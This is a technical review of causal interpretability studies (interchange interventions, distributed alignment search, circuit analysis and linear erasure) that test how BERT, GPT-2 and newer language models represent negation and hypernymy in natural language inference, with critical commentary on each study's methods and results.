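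One of their examples shows how a simpler variable can be mistaken for a more complex one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to decide whether a statement of the form "(A and B) or C" is true, then looked for where it stores the final answer. One candidate behaved as if it stored the answer in about 78% of exchanges. In most of the consistent subset, "A and B" was false. The final answer is then the same as C, so a vector that stores only C looks as if it stores the answer.

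The 78% figure is about what we should expect from such a vector. Suppose that A, B and C are each true half the time, independently, and that the vector stores only C. The exchange then succeeds whenever "A and B" has the same truth value in both inputs, which happens in 10 of 16 cases. It also succeeds in half of the other 6, so it succeeds in 13 of 16 cases overall, or 81%. A hypothesis that is wrong about what the vector stores can still score well above chance.

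In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that stores the language spoken in a city. Exchanging its contents between cities gave the predicted result only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Within either group, copying the language should change nothing, so these successes do not show that the exchange can change one language into another. The 2020 study guarded against this problem by requiring exchanges that change BERT's answer.

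### Scoring a whole hypothesis

Most later studies report one score instead of a list of subsets. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of exchanges after which the network gives the answer that the high-level causal model predicts:

IIA = matching exchanges / all exchanges tested.

If every exchange matches for every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means it is a simplified description that correctly predicts both the network's answers to ordinary inputs and the effects of changing its internal values. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that this is always relative to an alignment, the researcher's choice of which activation corresponds to which variable. The article describes the 2020 experiment as an early version of this kind of analysis.

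*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) distinguishes full abstraction from a weaker "interchange abstraction". Full abstraction requires the algorithm to predict what happens when we set the network's activations to arbitrary values. Interchange interventions use only values the network produces on real inputs, so even a perfect IIA leaves other values untested.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a tiny example of a network that always answers correctly without implementing the obvious algorithm. Its inputs p and q are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its task is to decide whether both are true. It computes two neurons,

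h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05. For every other input it is 0.55 or less, so the network always gives the right answer.

Now suppose that h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. Copying h₁ from a source input where only p is true into a base input where both are true should leave the answer "true", since p is the same in both. But h₁ is 0.50 in the base and 0.45 in the source, so copying it lowers the sum to exactly 1.00, and the network answers "false". Exchanging each of the two neurons for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 exchanges. Six fail, so the IIA is 81.25%.

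Each neuron also depends slightly on the other input. This never matters in ordinary use, but it causes errors when an intervention combines neuron values from different inputs. An IIA below 100% is hard to interpret because similar scores can have different causes. Here h₁ does mostly store p, and the failures come from small errors close to the threshold. In the GPT-2 example, a vector that stored a different variable had nearly the same score.

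### From single words to phrases

In 2021, Geiger and other researchers applied interchange interventions to MQNLI, an artificial dataset with more complicated sentences. In one example, the premise "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts the hypothesis "some angry baker does not eat some bread". An algorithm can find this relation by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. For instance, "stale bread" entails "bread", and "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread".

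This algorithm has a tree of intermediate variables, one for each pair of matching phrases, whereas INFER has only one, lexrel. The researchers looked for vectors in a fine-tuned BERT that represented these variables. They found that BERT implemented parts of the tree, while a simpler network showed no such structure. The BERT model was also only about 90% accurate on the test set.

The result goes further than the MoNLI experiment in one respect, because the relations between phrases depend on several words and how they fit together. But the match was again partial. In the 2022 follow-up, researchers tested whether BERT would solve the whole task if they trained it to store one of these relations completely.

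### Training the structure in

The method in the 2022 study is interchange intervention training. The researchers choose an algorithm and decide in advance which activation should store each variable. During training they carry out interchange interventions on the network and use the algorithm's predictions as the correct answers. They adjust the network's weights to reduce

the sum, over pairs of base and source inputs, of Loss(network's answer after the exchange, algorithm's answer after the exchange).

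If the loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. The loss can stay above zero even when the algorithm is a causal abstraction, because a network can choose the right answer every time without being fully confident in it.

The small network for "p and q" needed only one training step. Its weights changed slightly (the 0.45, for example, became about 0.50), and all 32 exchanges then succeeded. It answered the four ordinary inputs correctly before and after training, so testing its behaviour would not have revealed any change.

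For MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues chose the relation between the two verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". They trained BERT to store this relation in the vector at the first sentence's verb, and tried several layers. With layer 6 or later, BERT reached nearly 100% ordinary accuracy and IIA on the evaluation set. Earlier layers gave lower accuracy, perhaps because BERT needs several layers to combine the words of a phrase.

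They compared this with ordinary training on extra examples, which they created by moving verb phrases from one sentence pair to another. The ordinary training also produced perfect answers but very low IIA. The researchers conclude that BERT needs interchange intervention training to reach an interpretable solution.

The comparison shows only that BERT can solve MQNLI without having the structure where the researchers wanted it. A low score at that verb and layer does not rule out a similar variable somewhere else, because nothing in the extra examples favored storing the relation there.

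In the 2020 and 2021 experiments, the researchers trained BERT only to label sentences and then looked for an algorithm inside it, so a high IIA showed what BERT had learned. After interchange intervention training, a high IIA shows that the training worked and that BERT can implement the algorithm, but not that other BERT models do.

### Searching for directions instead of neurons

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) returned to finding structure, using distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS has nearly the same training objective as interchange intervention training, but it adjusts only the alignment and leaves the network unchanged. Later studies used DAS to compare constructions and languages.

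To exchange a subspace of any size between the base activation b and the source activation s, DAS computes

b′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)Rb + PRs].

Here R is a rotation, which describes the same vector using a new set of perpendicular axes. The matrix P keeps the coordinates we want to exchange and sets the others to zero, while I − P does the opposite. The formula rotates both activations, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. When P keeps a single coordinate, the formula exchanges only the component along one direction.

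The paper illustrates why the rotation matters with another two-neuron network that decides whether p and q are both true. It computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Take a base input where only q is true and a source input where both are true. If we copy p from the source, both inputs will be true and the answer should change to "true".

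| | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (p = 0, q = 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source (p = 1, q = 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with h₁ copied from source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with rotated coordinate copied | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Copying the neuron h₁ fails, because h₁ depends on both p and q. To undo the rotation, we turn the axes back by 20 degrees:

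y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q.

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives the neuron values 0.60 and 1.28, so the network outputs "true" as predicted. Of the 32 possible exchanges, 2 fail with single neurons and none fail with the rotated coordinates. The network therefore implements the algorithm perfectly, though a researcher who tested only single neurons would have concluded that it doesn't.

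We can find the angle by hand in two dimensions, but in BERT's 768 dimensions DAS has to learn the rotation by gradient descent. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the position and the number of dimensions to exchange.

### A perfect score on MoNLI

The 2023 study used a new BERT model, trained first on MNLI and then on MoNLI until it answered every training and test example correctly. The researchers searched only the vector at the start marker, because a rotation covering every word would have been too large to learn. They tested an algorithm with two variables, the word relation and whether "not" is present, and two simpler alternatives. The table gives the IIA, in per cent, when each variable had a subspace of 256 dimensions.

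| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation and negation | 67 | 100 | 86 |
| Word relation only | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Identity of one noun | 88 | 96 | 88 |

At layer 9, BERT's answers matched INFER's predictions 100% of the time, to the nearest per cent, after every kind of exchange. Exchanging the relation changed the answer when it should, and so did exchanging the presence of "not". Smaller subspaces did nearly as well, with a two-variable score of 96% when each variable had 64 dimensions.

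These exchanges also distinguish a subspace that stores the word relation from one that stores only the final answer. About half of MoNLI's examples contain "not", so in about half of all random pairs one input is negated and the other isn't. In those pairs, copying the final answer would give the opposite result from copying the relation. A subspace that stored only the answer would therefore score about 50%, far below the score of the subspace DAS found.

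But according to the captions, the reported scores come from the same data the researchers used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. Choosing 256 dimensions out of 768 means setting about 131,000 independent numbers, and the training set for the word relation had only 10,000 examples, so some of the agreement may be overfitting. The researchers also created separate evaluation examples, which would provide a stronger test.

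A flexible search can also find a subspace that controls the answer but is not part of the model's normal computation. Geiger and colleagues checked for one version of this problem by running DAS on untrained networks, using a different task. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take the failure in small networks as evidence that DAS cannot create new behaviour out of random structure, but the result in large networks shows that having enough dimensions to choose from can raise the score by itself.

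The study also reports that DAS did better than a brute-force search over groups of neurons. That comparison is unreliable because the nine brute-force scores for MoNLI are identical to the nine for a different task, so at least one set is probably wrong. The 20-degree example, in which single neurons fail, does not depend on those scores.

### One relation or two words?

Even if the 100% score holds on new data, it doesn't show that BERT has computed lexrel by layer 9. Suppose the subspace stores the two nouns, "pugs" and "dogs", but not the relation between them. Copying the whole subspace then copies both nouns, and if later layers work out lexrel by comparing them, every exchange will still give the answer that INFER predicts.

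To test this, the researchers kept the word-relation subspace from layer 9 fixed and ran DAS again inside it, this time looking for a half of it that stores the identity of a single noun. If the subspace holds only an abstract relation, no such half should exist, because "specific to general" doesn't specify which words are involved.

The following example, without "not", shows how the predictions differ.

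| | Premise noun | Hypothesis noun | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | dogs | pugs | General to specific |
| Source input | organisms | animals | General to specific |
| After copying the relation | dogs | pugs | General to specific |
| After copying the hypothesis noun | dogs | animals | Specific to general |

The relation is the same in both inputs, so copying it should leave the answer at "no entailment". Copying the source's hypothesis noun should make BERT compare "dogs" with "animals" and answer "entailment".

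BERT's answers matched the predictions for copying a noun 97% to 98% of the time, depending on the size of the subspace. The researchers concluded that the apparent word relation was a "data structure" containing two words. On this reading, BERT has brought the two nouns together at the start marker by layer 9 but would still have to compare them in the last three layers.

The split counts against INFER as a description of BERT up to layer 9, because INFER computes the relation first and its later steps don't use the nouns. It does not show that BERT ignores the relation, since the answers still depend on which noun is more general and on whether "not" is present, and exchanging the negation subspace still works. The conflict with INFER is over when BERT compares the nouns, and whether it ever stores the result as a separate variable before combining it with "not".

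It is unclear which noun was used to test the split, because the paper's main text says the premise noun, while its appendix describes exchanging the hypothesis noun. The paper concludes that the subspace contains both nouns, which goes slightly beyond a test of one, although comparing them does require information about each. These scores also come from training data.

"Identity" may also be too strong a word. In the test, the new noun was always either more general or more specific than the one it was paired with, so BERT could pass if each half of the subspace stored only how general a noun is. Suppose "pugs" has a value of 1, "dogs" 2 and "animals" 3. If the premise contains "dogs", replacing 1 with 3 in the hypothesis would change the result of the comparison, even if BERT didn't store which animal either word refers to. Testing unrelated nouns, such as "dogs" and "vehicles", would help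 distinguish generality from identity. Either way, the subspace would hold two values that BERT still has to compare.

The scores also show that DAS can miss the best solution. Using DAS to search the whole layer 9 vector for one noun's identity gave 93% to 96%, slightly less than a later search inside the word-relation subspace. Every direction in that subspace is also in the whole vector, so the wider search evidently missed a better solution that was available to it. A failure to find a variable with DAS is therefore weaker evidence than a success.

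The 2020 result may also reflect nouns that BERT stores separately. That experiment exchanged vectors at the hypothesis noun in layer 3, where BERT could easily still be storing the word itself. Suppose the base input pairs the premise noun "dogs" with the hypothesis noun "pugs", and the source input pairs "dogs" with "animals". Copying the word "animals" into the base input would have the same effect as copying the relation, because the two inputs share a premise noun. Such overlaps are more likely in a subset built around only 13 hyponyms. Nobody has tested how many of the successful exchanges in the four subsets depend on them.

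BERT might still compute an abstract relation after layer 9. The word-relation subspace at layer 11 also scored 97% to 100%, and the researchers did not report trying to split it. If the same test failed there but exchanging the relation still worked, that would suggest that BERT compares the nouns in layer 10 or 11.

### A relation that did not split

The same method gave a different result on a simpler task, which suggests that DAS doesn't inevitably find a split. The task takes four objects, w, x, y and z, and asks whether the two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal:

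(w = x) = (y = z).

For example, the answer is "true" for A, A, B, B because both pairs are equal, and for A, B, C, D because neither is. It is "false" for A, B, C, C because only one pair is equal. The researchers represented each object by a random vector and trained a small three-layer network. The network answered perfectly, even for objects it had never seen.

The natural algorithm computes whether w equals x, computes whether y equals z, and compares the results. DAS found subspaces for these two relations in the first layer, with an IIA of up to 100%. The researchers then searched the "w equals x" subspace for a part that stored the identity of w, but the IIA was 50% to 51%, no better than chance. Searching the whole first layer for the identity of w also gave chance-level IIA, 49% to 52%.

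So this network seems to store whether two objects are equal without storing the objects, as the algorithm requires. The evidence is a failed search, and the MoNLI scores show that DAS can miss a good solution. But the gap on MoNLI was only a few percentage points, much smaller than the gap between chance and near-perfect agreement.

The two tasks may differ because of what the networks have to compare. A network can check whether two vectors are equal by subtracting one from the other, and the difference doesn't reveal what either vector was. Telling whether "dogs" is more general than "pugs" requires information about each word, not just a check for equality. BERT also has information about words from pretraining, whereas the small network was given random vectors that carried no meaning. The experiments don't separate these possible explanations.

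## How do newer language models handle negation and hypernymy?

Geiger and colleagues had to train BERT on negated examples before it could judge them correctly. Some newer language models can judge simple negated sentences without such training, and researchers have found activations in these models that control how "not" affects the answer. Researchers have also found a circuit that GPT-2 uses to name a word's hypernym. But none of this work tests the combination that the BERT experiments focused on, in which a model has to work out which of two words is more general and reverse the relation when "not" applies to them.

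### Four tests of negation

Four studies intervene on negation in models that predict text from left to right, each using a different task. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (*Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, 2026) asked models to judge a claim against stated assumptions. For example, "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (*How Language Models Process Negation*, 2026) used unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, 2026) used questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, 2026) measured how negation changes the probability of a particular next word.

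| Study | Main models for interventions | Source of the answer | Expected response to "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini | The sentences in the prompt | "True", "false" or "cannot be determined" |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | General knowledge | A word outside the negated category |
| Yoon and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | A recalled fact | Any suitable answer except the original one |
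| Al Mofael and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | The model's next-word probabilities | A change in the probability of one word |

A model can answer the question about Spain by avoiding "Madrid" and naming another city, without working out what follows from a negated sentence. Of the four tasks, only the one with assumptions and claims requires that inference, so it is the closest to natural language inference.

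How well a model appears to perform can also depend on the task. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answered "true" to nearly everything Doan and colleagues asked. But when Zhou and colleagues added "not" to their sentences, the base version shifted its preference in the right direction in 97.4% of cases.

### The polarity composition hypothesis

Doan and colleagues propose that a model checks whether an assumption and the claim describe the same event, and then compares their polarity (whether each sentence affirms the event or denies it). Let a be the polarity of the assumption and c the polarity of the claim, with 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one. Let m be 1 if the two sentences have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. Then

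relative polarity = a × c

result = m × relative polarity.

A result of 1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means "cannot be determined". For the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", a is −1, c is 1 and m is 1, so the result is −1 and the claim is false. If the claim is "John visited PlaceB", m is 0, so the result is 0 regardless of polarity. With several assumptions, the formula adds up their results. At most one assumption matches the claim, and the others add 0.

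The researchers first checked whether models answer as the formula predicts. Three of seven open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B) scored above 85% on every test. In prompts with three assumptions, adding or removing "did not" in the matching assumption changed Qwen3-8B's logit difference between "true" and "false" by 14.29 on average. The same change in a non-matching assumption changed it by only 0.39.

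They then used DAS, which learns a subspace to exchange between two inputs, to look for each variable in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They included controls because a successful exchange might simply copy the source input's answer. For example, the base input might be "John did not visit PlaceA" followed by the claim "John visited PlaceA", with both polarities reversed in the source input. Both inputs have the answer "false", but copying only one polarity from the source should change the base input's answer to "true".

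| What the copied subspace holds | Base value | Source value | Answer after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | Affirmative | Negative | True |
| Polarity of the assumption | Negative | Affirmative | True |
| Relative polarity | Opposite | Opposite | False |
| The finished answer | False | False | False |

Another control separates the polarity of the assumption from the polarity of the claim. If the source differs from the base only in the assumption's polarity, copying the claim's polarity should change nothing.

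The next table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for each variable, in per cent, at the end of the claim and at the point where the model answers. Each score is the subspace's lowest across the controls, so a failure on one control isn't averaged away. The test events were separate from the training events, which was not the case for the 2023 BERT scores.

| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
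|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Whether the events match | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |

Both models seem to represent the polarities separately at the end of the claim and to have mostly combined them by the time they answer. They also depend on these subspaces. Replacing a subspace's contents at the end of the claim with those from random examples lowered accuracy by 36 to 60 percentage points more than doing the same to a random subspace of equal size.

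The near-perfect scores for relative polarity are less informative than they look because, when the events match, equal polarities always mean "true" and opposite ones always mean "false". Doan and colleagues acknowledge that a subspace holding only the final answer would therefore pass every control behind those scores.

### Where the hypothesis holds and where it fails

A source whose events do not match can show whether the subspace holds relative polarity or the finished answer. If both sentences in the source are affirmative, its relative polarity is 1, but its answer is "cannot be determined". Suppose we copy the subspace from this source into a base whose events match and whose answer is "true". The base's answer should stay "true" if the subspace holds relative polarity, but change to "cannot be determined" if the subspace holds the finished answer.

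Copying from a non-matching source changed the answer almost every time. When the source and base had opposite relative polarity, the answer reversed in more than 99% of cases, as predicted. But when they had the same relative polarity, the answer stayed the same in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the model and position, compared with 85.5% to 98.4% for sources with matching events.

How the researchers trained DAS may explain this. Whenever the training data paired a non-matching source with a matching base, the two had opposite relative polarities, so the right response was always to reverse the answer. A subspace that reversed the answer for every non-matching source would have done just as well in training as one that carried relative polarity. The subspace DAS found is not a general record of whether two polarities agree, though a better one may exist. Doan and colleagues suggest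 the models might compute relative polarity only for matching events, or represent it differently when the events don't match.

The researchers also tested whether event matching and relative polarity work together. They started with a base whose events did not match, then copied the value for "match" from one source and relative polarity from a second. The events in the second source did not match either, so its own answer was "cannot be determined", and the "true" or "false" that the formula predicted could not have been copied from it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the predicted answer.

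| Model | Predicted answer | Better of the two copies alone | Both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | False | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini | True | 12.5 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | False | 0.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | True | 2.8 | 98.5 |

The two subspaces clearly interact, since neither has much effect alone. But the relative polarity in this experiment always came from non-matching events, the case in which the transfer test failed, so it is unclear whether the second copy carried relative polarity or some other signal that moves the model towards "true" or "false".

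The researchers used DAS to learn subspaces from sentences with "did not", then tested them on five other forms: "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". The relative-polarity subspace scored at least 96.8% on all five. This is unsurprising if the subspace holds the finished answer, because "true" and "false" mean the same thing whichever form of negation is used. The subspaces for the separate polarities are a better test. At the end of the claim, they scored 50% to 67% on "failed to", which contains no negation word, compared with 68% to 88% in the main experiment.

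The results on natural text were also mixed. Doan and colleagues selected 620 MNLI examples in which negating the premise or the hypothesis reverses the label. Qwen3-8B answered 80.2% correctly and Phi-4 Mini 54.8%. Copying relative polarity at the point where the model answers had the predicted effect on its preference between "true" and "false" in 84% to 95% of cases. However, copying the opposite value at the end of the claim reversed the preference in only 62.0% of cases for Phi-4 Mini and 41.4% for Qwen3-8B. These results support a late true-or-false decision much more strongly than an earlier comparison of polarities.

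The hypothesis does not cover hypernymy or monotonicity. "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers", but the formula gives "cannot be determined" because the nouns differ. It also wrongly gives "cannot be determined" for "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA". In MoNLI, by contrast, the relation between the nouns varies, but the paired sentences always have the same polarity because either both contain "not" or neither does. The two sets of experiments therefore test different parts of negated inference and have no examples in common.

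### How "not" leads to a different answer

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways a model might complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model could suppress words associated with amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words such as "mammal".

Given one right and one wrong word, the six models tested preferred the right one for 92% to 97% of prompts without negation, but for only 45% to 58% of prompts with it. Adding "not" shifted the preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often too little to change which word the model preferred.

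To find out why, Zhou and colleagues stopped attention heads from bringing information to the last token from any token except the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking the heads around layer 14 made the model worse at negated prompts, while blocking those around layer 17 made it better. Blocking every head from a chosen layer upwards raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%. They picked the layer that worked best on these same prompts, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller. They conclude that some later heads follow simple associations, such as the one between "amphibian" and "frog", and outweigh the effect of "not".

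They then converted each attention layer's output directly into scores for words to see what the layer contributes. For more than 80% of prompts, at least one of the ten words that a layer promoted most was related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". For more than 30%, at least one of the most strongly suppressed words was related to the original concept. The researchers conclude that the models use both construction and suppression, but rely more on construction.

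The interventions show that the middle layers matter, but the comparison between construction and suppression depends on these word lists. The researchers searched nine layers, which gives 90 chances to find a related word for each prompt. Construction is also easier to detect because many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". The figures of 80% and 30% therefore do not measure how much each method contributes to the answer.

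Suppression is more prominent in the results of Yoon and colleagues, whose questions require the model to recall a fact. The eight models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated the original answer to a negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. The models did this more often when they had been confident in that answer.

When "not" successfully changed Gemma 3 12B's answer, information about it reached the last token mainly through other words, especially those that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Its effect on the last token's activation was similar across questions with different answers. Subtracting the average effect restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. At this point, "not" seems to act as a general signal to change the answer, before the model has settled on a replacement.

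Later components then changed in three ways:

1. Some attention heads drew less information from "Spain", which weakened the recall of "Madrid".
2. Other heads drew more information from "the capital of", which supported city names in general.
3. Certain MLP neurons promoted particular candidates, such as "Paris".

Restoring these heads or neurons to the values they had without negation changed the answer preference more than restoring random ones did. The researchers also used DAS to find one subspace for the category of the answer and another for preferences within that category. Negation shifted the preference subspace but left the category subspace largely unchanged.

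The neurons tended to favour the same candidates whatever the original answer was. This explains one kind of error, because neurons that favour "Paris" promote the wrong answer when the question is about France. In other errors, the response to "not" was too weak. One head's share of attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated it. Doubling the neurons' response to negation changed 41.4% of the repeated answers.

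Both studies found that "not" first affects the words it modifies, that this information then reaches the last token, and that a model can respond to negation and still give the wrong answer. In one study, the alternative "solid" depends on the negated word "gas", while in the other, "Paris" comes from a general preference among cities. The tasks could account for this difference, since "not a gas" leaves a few obvious possibilities but "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost every city in the world. Neither task requires a model to compare the polarity of two sentences, so these results neither support nor contradict the polarity composition hypothesis.

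The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret because of the way Al Mofael and colleagues measured negation. Their score for a target word t is

log P(t after the affirmative text) − log P(t after the negated text).

A positive score means that negation made the target word less likely. This is often the right response, since "France" should be less likely after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", but it is counted as a failure. The reported failure rate of 100% for sentences about capitals therefore means that GPT-2 lowered the probability of the target word every time.

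Using sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", Al Mofael and colleagues identified a few influential attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Copying these heads' outputs from the affirmative sentence into the negated one should make the two cases more alike and bring the score closer to zero. Instead, the average score, which was already positive, rose. This means that the target word became even less likely, further from its probability in the affirmative sentence. The researchers nevertheless take the rise as evidence that the heads carry an affirmative signal.

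On xNot360, a set of natural sentence pairs, switching the heads off lowered the score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. On the ability sentences, it had raised the score. The interventions show that these heads affect the target word, but not that they carry out negation.

### Naming a hypernym

An older paper, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), was the first circuit study to cover both agreement and hypernymy. It looked for circuits in GPT-2 Small for six tasks. In the hypernymy task, the model has to complete phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with "gems" or "gemstones". The replacement input names something from another category, such as cars. The task is hard for a model of this size, so the researchers kept only the 198 prompts on which the model clearly favoured the right words.

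The researchers defined a circuit as a subset of the model's connections. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, and testing them one at a time is slow, so they estimated each connection's effect from gradients. A gradient at a single point can be close to zero even when a larger change would alter the answer, so they averaged gradients at five points between the original and replacement inputs. To test a circuit, they kept its connections at their normal values and set all the others to their values from the replacement input.

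Hypernymy needed a much larger circuit than the other tasks. A circuit of 2,000 connections, about 6% of the total, fully reproduced the model's performance when it was found with one version of the averaging method. A circuit of the same size found with the single-point method reproduced only about half. Hanna and colleagues warn that the first circuit may have left out heads that work against the correct answer, which would make it look more complete than it is.

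The hypernymy circuit shares many components with the circuit for naming a capital's country. Both tasks require the model to retrieve a fact about a word. The hypernymy circuit did 61% as well as the country circuit on the country task, but the country circuit achieved only 20% on hypernymy. The hypernymy circuit also worked moderately well for subject–verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues think this is probably because of the circuit's size, so the result is not good evidence that GPT-2 handles the two tasks in the same way.

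Agreement has since received more attention from circuit researchers. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M on twelve tasks. Three of the tasks involve agreement and none involves hypernymy.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) intervened on hypernymy in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They placed word pairs in neutral sentences such as "Consider dog and animal together" and trained a probe to identify the relation from sparse autoencoder features. They then added the features with the largest probe weights to unrelated pairs, or removed them from related ones. The effects were weak in the two smaller models. The table gives the results for Llama.

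| Relation | Increase in unrelated pairs given this label after adding features | Related pairs that lost the correct label after removing features |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 69 points | 35% |
| Hyponym | 75 points | 41% |

Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, which makes it easy to add and hard to remove, while hyponymy depends on a more compact set of features. The table gives little support for this contrast, because both relations are easier to add than to remove, and by the same amount. However, removing the features reduced the probe's confidence more for hyponyms, lowering its standardised margin by 0.94, compared with 0.18 for hypernyms.

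The researchers measured the effect on the probe, not on Llama's output, so the experiment does not show whether Llama uses these features. They also chose the features by their weight in the probe, which makes a large effect on that probe more likely. A separate probe, trained on Llama's ordinary activations instead of autoencoder features, did not reliably identify which word was more general, a distinction that inference depends on. When the researchers swapped the words in hyponym pairs, so that "hypernym" became the correct label, this probe's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%.

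### Using hypernymy in an inference

A model that completes "diamonds, and other" with "gems" has named a hypernym, but it may only have learned which words often follow such phrases. To reason from the relation, it would have to infer, for example, that something true of all gems is true of diamonds.

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) tests how language models extend properties from a category to its members. Models extended properties more readily between similar nouns, and similarity explained many of their errors. DAS located subspaces that control these inferences, and these subspaces reflected both similarity and category membership. A model might therefore extend a property from birds to robins partly because the two nouns are similar. By contrast, the relation stored in INFER, the algorithm that Geiger and colleagues tested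 on BERT, records only which noun is more general.

This is the closest any of the studies of newer models comes to the word relation in the BERT experiments, but it does not involve negation. None of these studies shows whether a model such as Qwen3-8B computes the relation between two nouns and reverses it under "not". To find out, researchers could choose a model that already answers MoNLI examples correctly, copy the word relation from a sentence pair without "not" into a pair with it, and check whether the answer changes as INFER predicts. They would also have to test whether the copied subspace holds the relation itself or the two nouns separately, a question that complicated the BERT result.

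Other parts of the original question also remain open for these models. The interventions do not cover downward contexts created by words such as "every". They also do not cover two negations that apply to the same noun and cancel out, which is the case in which DeBERTa failed after training on MoNLI. Doan and colleagues included pairs in which the assumption and the claim are both negative, but each sentence contains only one negation.

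## When does an intervention mislead?

An intervention gives a false negative when the answer stays the same even though the model uses the property. It gives a false positive when the answer changes through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary sentences. Erasure is especially prone to false negatives. False positives are a greater risk for methods such as DAS, which search for whatever part of an activation changes the answer.

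### Erasing the features that determine the answer

In 2023 Rozanova and colleagues tested erasure on a task where they knew what information a model has to use. In NLI-XY, the dataset of noun pairs inserted into contexts, the correct label depends only on the relation between the nouns and the monotonicity of the context. They ran the linear erasure method INLP on the final-layer vector at the start marker. The classifier chooses the label directly from that vector.

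The table gives the results for two RoBERTa models with extra training after MNLI. Both began at about 80% accuracy.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy in model A, before → after (%) | Change in model A's NLI accuracy (points) | Change in model B's NLI accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 80.6 → 40.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Monotonicity | 87.7 → 41.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Both together | 64.5 → 20.5 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
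| The correct label | 78.1 → 40.6 | −1.6 | −16.5 |

Model A is right 80% of the time, so it is hard to believe that it barely uses its own information about the answer. Yet these figures, taken at face value, imply exactly that, and also that neither model makes much use of word relations or monotonicity.

Rozanova and colleagues blame the small number of dimensions that INLP deletes. For a property with two or three values, it deletes only a few directions per round, out of 1,024 in these models. They suspect the rest of the vector holds redundant copies of the information. Deleting a few random directions has no effect either, so the usual random control can't show whether the property is unused or the deletion was too small.

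Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because INLP is supposed to continue until a new linear probe fails, which should remove the copies too. The researchers set aside nonlinear information because the classifier is, they say, linear. But a linear classifier that still gets 78% of labels right would be a successful linear probe, and the trained probes had fallen to 41%. Either those probes missed some linear information or the classifier isn't linear. RoBERTa's standard classifier does include a nonlinear step, so it may use information that linear probes can't detect.

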